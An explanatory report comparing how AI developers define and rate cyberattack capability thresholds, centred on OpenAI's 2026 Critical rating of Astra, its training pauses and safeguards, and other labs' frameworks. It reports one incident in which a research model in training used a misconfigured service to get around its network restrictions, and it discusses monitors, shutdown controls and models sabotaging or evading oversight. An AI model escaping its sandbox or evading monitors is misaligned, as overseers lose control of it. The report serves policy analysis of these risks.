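OpenAI has since called it the first model that it "treated as" High. In its governance framework, OpenAI explained that it had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice brings in safeguards early, but a High label alone therefore doesn't prove that a model can do what the threshold describes. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, as High too.

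In August OpenAI applied similar caution to Astra at the next level up, Critical. On 6 August, test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI posted *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay the release.

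On 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had found it to be Critical. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, after more automated tests and expert-led attempts to break into a hardened browser and operating system.

OpenAI explained the designation by describing a model that, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter, because a person who chooses the target, supplies the tools and restarts a failed attempt has intervened without guiding each step. OpenAI's explanation would also not have been enough under the 2023 wording, because it does not show that Astra can exploit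 all software. Astra could still have qualified by planning and executing a novel attack from a general goal.

The 2023 framework included a hypothetical scenario in which OpenAI's staff predict a Critical cyber rating six months ahead. In that scenario, the company stops training the model until safeguards can bring the risk down to High, and seeks an outside audit before development reaches the Critical level. With Astra, the public warning came within days of test results on a model that already existed. OpenAI then spent about three and a half weeks strengthening and testing its safeguards before confirming the rating.

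Those safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take on its own. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It also ran monitors that stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action, while a task running in another company's software stops. OpenAI acknowledged that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

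On 5 November OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. The rating was unsurprising because the model is a version of Astra and, according to OpenAI, outperforms it on most cybersecurity tasks, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

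The two ratings came with different access rules. Mehraj reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work, but opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all the programme's customers on the same day. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all of them over the following weeks. It had suggested this kind of safeguard in 2023, noting that releasing a model only to trusted parties might reduce the risk enough.

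### What OpenAI paused

In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate standards of protection, but in summer 2026 it paused only some kinds of work, for different lengths of time. Some of these pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the results they want.

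| Work affected | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused it immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Paused it for two weeks | Continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
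| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | Restarted it on 28 August |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Paused it, as announced on 7 August | Kept a significant number of these workloads paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Was still holding them back on 1 September |

OpenAI did not halt development completely. On 7 August it presented its new controls as a way to continue developing Astra safely. It restarted the large training run four days before it rated Astra Critical, and released the model two days after the rating. Still, Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

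Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the duty began. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI can answer that it had adequate safeguards by then and had no reason to halt. But a company could then postpone the duty by postponing the rating. OpenAI partly closed this gap in the 2025 framework by also requiring extra safeguards during development for models it forecast would become Critical. The August measures are closer to these extra safeguards than to a halt.

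It also depends on whether OpenAI had specified a standard. An appendix to the 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards, ways to test them and required security practices for High, but has nothing comparable for Critical. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI described many protective measures but did not set out a Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

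OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. It did not give that level in the announcement, so readers can see that Astra improved on the earlier model but not whether 91.5% easily met the requirement, barely met it, or fell short and other safeguards made up the difference. OpenAI may have an internal standard, since it had promised to specify one but not to publish it.

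A later, broader pause followed an incident rather than a rating. On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfigured internet service to get around its network restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome.

### The unfinished revision

OpenAI made its first Critical rating before it published its rewritten framework. On 18 August it said the revision would bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures and better reflect future models. Two weeks later it rated Astra by the April 2025 threshold, and in the announcement it linked the framework's name to its page about the 2025 update.

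OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the April 2025 text by 18 November 2026, when it issued a statement on safeguards. It therefore still seems to use that text's definition of the cyber category and its High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for successive stages of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After releasing the model outside the company, OpenAI protects against both misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

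ITHome gave more detail about the first two stages. OpenAI no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet, and it isolates them with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. Its staff can also use a system called Control Room to stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the job has no shutdown mechanism of its own.

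Once employees use a model internally, they may give it access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and company systems. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on real-time monitoring for data leaks and attempts to bypass restrictions. OpenAI also requires a "safety case", with stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as intended, and accepts that this slows releases.

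OpenAI can use these stages to decide which protections a model needs during training, internal use or commercial release. It still needs capability thresholds to decide how good at hacking a model must be before those protections become stricter. ITHome reported no new threshold or cyber definition in the November statement.

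## How other developers define the category

Developers disagree about where a cyber threshold belongs, and Anthropic's current voluntary policy doesn't contain one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, among others. The list predates Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2026 policy revisions.

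### Anthropic: a watch list, then no entry

Until early 2026, Anthropic kept cyberattack on a watch list. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for two kinds of capability, one concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other automated AI research, and required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that Anthropic wanted to investigate further.

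Anthropic defined the capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. The words "enhance or automate" cover both a model that helps a skilled attacker and one that carries out the attack itself. "Destructive" is harder to apply, because a thief who copies a company's payroll records destroys nothing. The intrusion example suggests that Anthropic meant to include covert theft as well as sabotage, but the definition leaves this unclear.

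A model with this capability did not automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to consult cyber experts, test models before or after release, and record any important results. It would also consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing such models in phases. Anthropic had to assume a model had crossed a weapons or research threshold unless it could show otherwise. This rule could not apply to cyber operations, which had no threshold.

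Anthropic said it was waiting because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards to require, and because stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example if defenders could use similar capabilities. For weapons, by contrast, it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

The company intended to settle the cyber threshold in a later version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, instead dropped the cyber entry. Its table of thresholds covers four threats:

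- production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- production of new kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily;
- automation of research in fields that could upset the balance of power.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps these four threats with some rewording and still has no cyber threshold. The policy gives no reason for this, but its definition of catastrophic risk suggests one. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and wants to focus the policy on the risks it ranks highest. A ransomware wave that cost companies billions of dollars could be disastrous and still not meet that definition.

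In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi, who had also criticised OpenAI's 2023 thresholds, called Anthropic's exclusion of cyberattacks odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. That argument is weaker if cyberattacks contribute to the other threats. A model that is good at hacking could help a thief steal another model's weights, or could get around the monitoring its developer relies on to detect sabotage.

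Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a model that inserts and exploits security vulnerabilities in important code it writes for an AI company or government. Anthropic's policy therefore covers hacking as a means of sabotage from inside an organisation, but none of the four threats covers a criminal who uses the same skill to shut down a hospital from outside.

Anthropic addresses cyber risk in documents other than its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a post about California's AI transparency law, it introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers "cyber offense" and sorts models into tiers of capability. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, while the compliance framework meets legal duties. OpenAI includes cyberattack in both its voluntary and its legal document. When Anthropic releases a model, it also tests for capabilities with both dangerous and beneficial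 uses and publishes the results in a system card.

Anthropic can restrict a dangerous model without a threshold. In 2026, it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, generally available. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card as saying that this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. One reading was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter's milder reading was that the model posed specific threats of a different kind from those the policy addresses. On either reading, the policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the model more widely.

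Cyber risk has since become harder for Anthropic to leave out of its risk assessments. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found no cyber chapter or rating in the company's latest assessment, but judged cyber to be the largest cause of change in the document.

### Google DeepMind: from two levels to one

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines the cyber domain as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". This definition covers even a model that only translates a phishing email. The threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level, is much narrower. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

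Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a model's help raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 1% to 3%, it adds 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion a year, in expected harm, even though the attack will probably not happen. The threshold gives no figure for "severe", so an assessor would still have to decide whether $1 billion is enough. The assessor would also need to estimate how many people would try such an attack and how well their targets could defend themselves, and a test of the model can't measure either.

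"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach the level even if a competitor's model already offered the same help. Google DeepMind can take the competitor's model into account later, when it decides whether to release its own.

Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources, but its cyber threshold does not specify an attacker. A model that helped only a large intelligence agency could therefore meet the cyber threshold if the agency would use it to do enough extra damage. Google DeepMind treats the cyber domain as misuse, meaning a malicious person uses the model, and covers misaligned models under separate capability levels.

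Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels that depended less on estimates of harm. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one on national infrastructure. The second version, from February 2025, kept the autonomy level and replaced the enablement level with an uplift level, which a model reached if it greatly assisted high-impact attacks, reducing their cost or resource requirements by at least 90%.

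In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework kept only the uplift level and defined it by expected harm. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The change also removed the level that applied most clearly to automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, which now count only if they have a high impact and add enough expected harm.

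Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that fall short of severe harm. Google DeepMind set these lower levels for weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattack. It also strengthened the security it recommends for dangerous models, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard, "Security Level 2+", adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups to a baseline from the research organisation RAND.

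Several steps follow when a model approaches or reaches the cyber level:

- An "alert threshold" warns that a model may reach the level before its next full assessment. Google DeepMind then examines how close the model is and prepares a response.
- Once a model reaches the level, the company recommends Security Level 2+ for its weights.
- Before releasing the model outside the company, it must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree.
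- If the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to inform the authorities.

Google DeepMind does not require the safety case for further development or internal use, since it considers its ordinary staff controls enough against misuse by insiders. It may also accept weaker security than recommended if it judges this adequate, for instance because models with similar capabilities have no better protection.

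Google DeepMind acknowledged that states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. However, it expected automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, so it did not think that security stricter than the level it chose would be worth the harm to innovation. Anthropic had made a similar point about defence in 2025 to explain why it set no threshold.

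The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, classifies Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as qualitative in its comparison *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Two careful assessors could run the same tests and still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

### Meta: a list of outcomes

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the wording described here in 2025, and any of them may have revised it since.

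Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from the disasters it is meant to prevent. For each one, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it and asks how much a model would contribute. Version 1.1, from February 2025, lists three cyber outcomes:

- the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows good security practice, with current updates and multi-factor authentication;
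- the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them;
- widespread economic damage to people or companies through long-form fraud and scams on a large scale.

Meta's fraud outcome extends the category beyond attacks on computer systems. A model might hold thousands of conversations at once, pretend to be a romantic partner in each, and persuade the victims to send money after several weeks. This scam clearly fits Meta's definition, but not OpenAI's from 2023.

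Meta includes only long-form scams that cause widespread damage. The earlier example of a call in a finance director's cloned voice doesn't qualify, because the deception is short and the loss falls on one company. If a model made the same call to fifty thousand companies, the damage would be widespread, but it would still be debatable whether a short call counts as long-form fraud.

Including fraud has a practical advantage for Meta because scammers already use its services to find victims. But it also makes the category harder to test, because Meta needs separate tests for hacking and fraud, though it reports both under one heading.

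Meta's two upper risk levels are Critical and High. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned release. Meta then stops development and limits access to a small group of experts. A model is High if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. Meta does not release such a model until safeguards have lowered the risk to Moderate.

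The word "uniquely" makes Meta's Critical level harder to reach. If attackers could already carry out a scenario with another company's model, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. Google DeepMind rules out this argument in its threshold by comparing the model with a world without generative AI.

### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that give significant uplift to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Microsoft rates models from Low to Critical and requires further safeguards for the top two levels, High and Critical. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

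Amazon described the attacker most precisely, as a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it enables such a person to discover new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The help must go beyond what existing tools and published research offer. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above the threshold without appropriate safeguards. Evaluators can recruit people with this level of skill and compare their results with and without the model, which is easier than estimating the expected harm to society. But the threshold would miss a model that is useful only to experts, even if they could do far more damage with it.

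xAI's Risk Management Framework is narrower about targets and more exact about harm. It focuses on requests with a real risk of causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its main numerical limit measures safeguards rather than capability. The company aims for a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. A very capable model that refuses reliably could meet this limit, while a weaker one that answers everything would fail.

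Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The framework treats cyber offence and persuasion as separate risk areas. Assessors consider where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. They then place the model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can be released normally, with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

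### The definitions side by side

The table compares the cyber wording in each framework.

| Framework | What attackers target | Who acts | Level of help | Fraud and defence | What the threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Not specified; the examples involve software and networks | A person with the model's help, or the model itself | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | No fraud; defence is a reason for setting no threshold | No threshold; assessment only |
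| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No cyber entry | No cyber entry | No cyber entry | Neither | No threshold; cyber tiers are in a separate legal document |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Any target, if the attack has a high impact | A malicious person of any skill | Enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | No fraud; defence is a reason for moderate security | A safety case and approval before outside release |
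| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) | Well-protected company networks, popular software, and victims of fraud | A person using largely automated attacks or scams | Uniquely enables a scenario (Critical) or gives significant uplift (High) | Fraud is an outcome; defenders' speed matters for zero-days | No release at High; development stops at Critical |
| Microsoft (2025) | Any target, including critical infrastructure | Someone seeking to cause major disruption | Significant uplift | Neither | Further safeguards, or a pause if they are not enough |
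| Amazon (2025) | Systems with new and valuable vulnerabilities | A moderately skilled person | Material uplift beyond existing tools | Neither | No deployment without safeguards |
| xAI (2025) | Critical infrastructure | A malicious user | Help that risks over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Neither | A limit on how often the model answers restricted requests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Depends on where people use the model | Depends on the source of the threat | Depends on the model's capability | Persuasion is a separate area | Controlled release in the yellow zone; suspension in the red zone |

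A company may have firm rules for a threshold that is hard to reach. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its Critical threshold, but to reach it, the model must uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent. Amazon makes a weaker commitment, but its threshold covers hacking of a more ordinary kind.

### One model under each framework

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software of ordinary companies, write working exploits and enter their networks. A user with some training only has to choose a target and start the task. The model succeeds against most medium-sized manufacturers, law firms and retailers, but fails against a well-defended bank or power company. It is not especially good at deceiving people. The table gives its most likely rating before any safeguards.

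| Framework | Likely result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | High, but not Critical | It automates useful attacks but cannot break hardened systems |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | On the watch list | It finds new zero-days, but there is no threshold to cross |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber rating | The policy has no cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Reaches the autonomy level | Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations are enough |
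| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Uncertain | The expected harm must reach severe scale |
| Meta | Probably High | It makes progress towards a listed outcome but fails against the best-protected networks |
| Microsoft | Uncertain | The attacks must be highly disruptive or destructive |
| Amazon | Probably crosses the threshold | A moderately skilled user can find and exploit new flaws |
| xAI | Probably outside the main concern | The victims are not critical infrastructure |
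| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Probably yellow | It is clearly dangerous, but the result also depends on its users and setting |

Meta and Amazon might disagree because they describe the target differently. Meta counts the automated compromise of a company's network as a catastrophic outcome only if the network follows good security practice. If many of the model's victims already install updates promptly and use multi-factor authentication, the model may achieve that outcome, and its rating could rise to Critical. Amazon requires new and valuable vulnerabilities, so it might exclude flaws in an accounting program that few companies use. It does not require the target to have good defences.

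Google DeepMind gives more weight to the number of attacks than to the strength of any one target. If criminals used a model to attack 10,000 companies and each lost $100,000, the total damage would be $1 billion. If they attacked only twenty companies, it would be $2 million, even though the model was equally skilled. The $1 billion case would also reach xAI's figure for damage, but not meet its condition about critical infrastructure.

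These ratings lead to different duties. Amazon could not deploy the model without safeguards, and Meta could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Google DeepMind would need a safety case only if it decided the model had reached the level set in its framework. Under its current voluntary policy, Anthropic would have no cyber-specific duty to restrict the model, although it could choose to do so, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. A strong cyber result alone would not require Anthropic to seek outside review of its risk report, because that duty depends partly on the threshold for automated AI research.

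Small changes to the example would alter the outcome under only some of the frameworks. If the model also became very good at long romance scams, Meta would have another reason to restrict it, but Amazon's cyber rating would stay the same. If only experts could operate the model, it might no longer meet Amazon's threshold, while Google DeepMind would ask whether those experts could still cause severe harm. If the model could break into power companies, xAI's framework would clearly apply, and OpenAI would have to consider a Critical rating.

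A numerical threshold could remove some of this uncertainty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its own recommendation, includes a tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own and cost no more than human experts. A model reaches this tier if it can solve offensive security challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, and do so half the time. The company would need strong protection against theft of the weights before developing such a model, and before release it would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted its advanced cyber capabilities.

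Two evaluators using the same challenges should usually agree on whether the model has reached this tier, but the result would depend on which challenges they chose. The hypothetical model might solve eight-hour problems based on ordinary company networks but fail equally long ones based on a bank's defences.

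## Which kinds of help to an attacker count

Almost any misuse of a model in a cyberattack can be classified by which stage of the attack the model helps with, how much it helps, and whom it helps. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) similarly divides the subject by attack phase and type of attacker.

Help can range from a piece of information, such as the meaning of an error message, to a complete attack. In between, a model might save the payroll thief time by writing a script he could have written himself, or it might supply a skill he lacks by turning a flaw in the web server into a working exploit.

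The value of this help depends on the attacker. An explanation of how web servers work is useless to a professional, but a novice may be unable to start without it. A novice with a zero-day exploit for a power company's network might not know what to do once inside, but a state's hackers would.

### Uplift and automation

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers attackers who used the company's Claude models, investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

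*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, as when a novice produces working ransomware for the first time. Throughput uplift lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale, as when a gang attacks fifty companies a month instead of ten.

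Automation means the model does the work without a person guiding each step. The term describes how a person and a model divide the work, so evaluators can observe automation without knowing what the person could have done alone.

A model can automate a lot and provide little uplift. Free programs have scanned the internet for unpatched servers for years, so a model that does the same scan by itself adds almost nothing. Uplift can also be very large when the attacker types every command himself. For example, an experienced attacker might need months to understand an unfamiliar industrial controller, and a model that answers his questions could cut this to a week.

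Automation does increase throughput when human time is the only thing limiting the number of attacks. If the model does a fraction *a* of the work and the total amount of work stays the same, one person can run this many times more attacks:

throughput = 1 / (1 − a)

If a model does half the work of an attack, a gang can carry out twice as many attacks. At 80% it can carry out five times as many, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. The number of attacks therefore depends most on the last few steps that still need a person. In practice the gain may be smaller, because someone has to check the model's mistakes or because the gang has too few people to negotiate ransoms. This calculation also doesn't apply to a novice who can't do the remaining 10%, because he may not complete any attacks successfully.

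### OpenAI's 2023 levels as a scale of help

The four cyber levels in OpenAI's 2023 framework range from small amounts of help to complete automation. OpenAI rated help with work such as translation and data analysis Low because the skills are not very specialised, though it acknowledged that this work takes up much of an attacker's effort. Summarising stolen emails, for example, mostly takes good English and a general understanding of the politics or technology involved.

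That reasoning applies better to a small criminal gang than to an intelligence agency. An agency that has stolen ten million emails may have plenty of people who can read them but not nearly enough time. A model that finds the fifty important messages could be more useful to it than another exploit.

OpenAI suggested a twofold time saving for the Medium level, so a professional who needed ten hours to turn a known exploit into an attack would need less than five. OpenAI said this level also covered less skilled groups, possibly working for states, that rely on phishing (deceptive messages that get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files) and on tools they have bought.

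OpenAI used uplift to measure help up to Medium, and automation above that. Medium had no upper limit on the time saved. A model that made professionals twenty times faster but needed their guidance at each step would still have been Medium, because both routes to High required work "without human intervention". The distinction mattered because OpenAI could release a Medium model.

### Finding vulnerabilities

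In 2023, OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of the Low level because it considered the harm to come from using an exploit. At the High level, finding vulnerabilities counted only if the model could also develop proofs of concept. OpenAI argued that a model that found only the kinds of vulnerabilities attackers could already buy cheaply would not give them anything scarce.

In 2025, OpenAI made "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" sufficient for High. This criterion does not mention hardened targets, so flaws in ordinary business software can count if they would be useful in a real attack. But it pairs discovery with exploitation, so a model that found thousands of flaws but could not exploit any would not clearly qualify, though OpenAI could argue that the model removed a bottleneck in some other way.

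The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it has become less useful as attackers automate both. When a software company releases a security fix, attackers compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, then build an exploit to use against customers who have not installed the fix. Google found that attackers increasingly use language models for this, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. If one system does both jobs in sequence, there is little point in treating discovery as harmless until exploitation begins.

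### Which stages cost attackers most

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI is most dangerous where it sharply reduces the money, time or skill needed for a previously demanding step in an attack, such as finding a zero-day, which can take an expert months. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

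To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with other records of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing;
- malware, such as ransomware;
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept or alter communications;
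- SQL injection, which makes a website run an attacker's database commands;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants a harmful script in a web page.

The researchers divided each attack into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They then asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would cost for a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, to repeat thirteen notable attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The researchers converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

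| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the exploit or harmful program | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses it to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
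| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, changes or destroys data | 18% | 5 |

On these figures, a model that made weaponisation free would cut the total cost by 36%, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making installation free would cut it by only 3%. Even a model that made both weaponisation and reconnaissance free would cut the total by 55%, well short of the 90% reduction that Google DeepMind's framework required for its uplift level in early 2025. A model would have to help at almost every stage to reach 90%.

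With only thirteen attacks in the sample, one can change the averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for the last stage drops from 18% to 11%. The survey also measures what takes a professional's time, which may not be what stops an amateur. Installation takes a Google specialist little time, but someone who cannot do it will lose access as soon as the victim restarts the computer. The method is therefore better at identifying where a model would increase throughput than where it would enable new people to attack.

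### Social engineering

The Google DeepMind researchers put phishing first on their list of attack types, but OpenAI has never given social engineering a clear place in its cyber category. In 2023, it put social engineering tests under persuasion, but also mentioned phishing groups when explaining the Medium cyber level. A model rated Medium for persuasion produced content as convincing as typical human writing. OpenAI compared the effect on scams and social engineering to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

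A model that wrote good phishing emails could therefore be rated Medium in both categories and still qualify for release. To be rated High in persuasion, it had to be as persuasive as someone who could change national opinion, which is far more persuasive than a scammer needs to be to fool a payroll clerk.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research. He thought a very persuasive model could do harm that was hard to reverse, because the people it had persuaded would not want to stop it. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supported the removal. It expressed some concern about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing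 people's opinions, which had been OpenAI's focus.

Neither argument settles how to treat phishing, which can cause great harm without changing anyone's opinions. OpenAI now has no separate tracked category for social engineering, but social engineering could still contribute to a High cyber rating. For example, if a shortage of people who can write convincing messages in Japanese limits attacks on Japanese companies, a model that writes those messages removes a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations. Deception counts in this way only if it is part of an operation against computer systems. To cover other deception, a developer has to list it separately, as Meta did with fraud.

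### Can a threshold based on automation miss a large boost?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a different criticism of the High cyber threshold. The threshold refers to "automating" attacks, but models might greatly increase what human attackers can do before they can automate the work. If a thousand professional criminals each became five times as productive, the effect would be the same as adding four thousand criminals, even if none of them ever let the model work alone.

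OpenAI can reply that its threshold mentions automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks. The shortage of skilled attackers is one such bottleneck, and making each attacker five times as productive relieves it.

This is the better reading of the threshold, but it may not help much in practice. Both of OpenAI's examples involve automation, and OpenAI describes the resulting danger as "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Evaluators who design tests around those examples would measure what the model can do alone. OpenAI also no longer gives a figure, such as twice the time saved, for how large a boost must be to count. thezvi regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels because they had made it easier to compare models that were not yet dangerous.

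The commentary that raised the objection also gave a reason to worry less. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and it can then withdraw the model. It cannot do this once the weights are public or stolen.

### What most recorded misuse looks like

The available records suggest that people still do much of the work in most attacks that involve AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them (68%), worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The semi-autonomous and fully autonomous attacks rose from none of the 27 incidents in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026.

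These are counts of published reports. Security companies may prefer to write about autonomous attacks rather than minor uses of AI, such as correcting a criminal's spelling, which would exaggerate the trend. Only 57 of the incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the database grades the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. Two thirds used it to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised system to others on the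 network.

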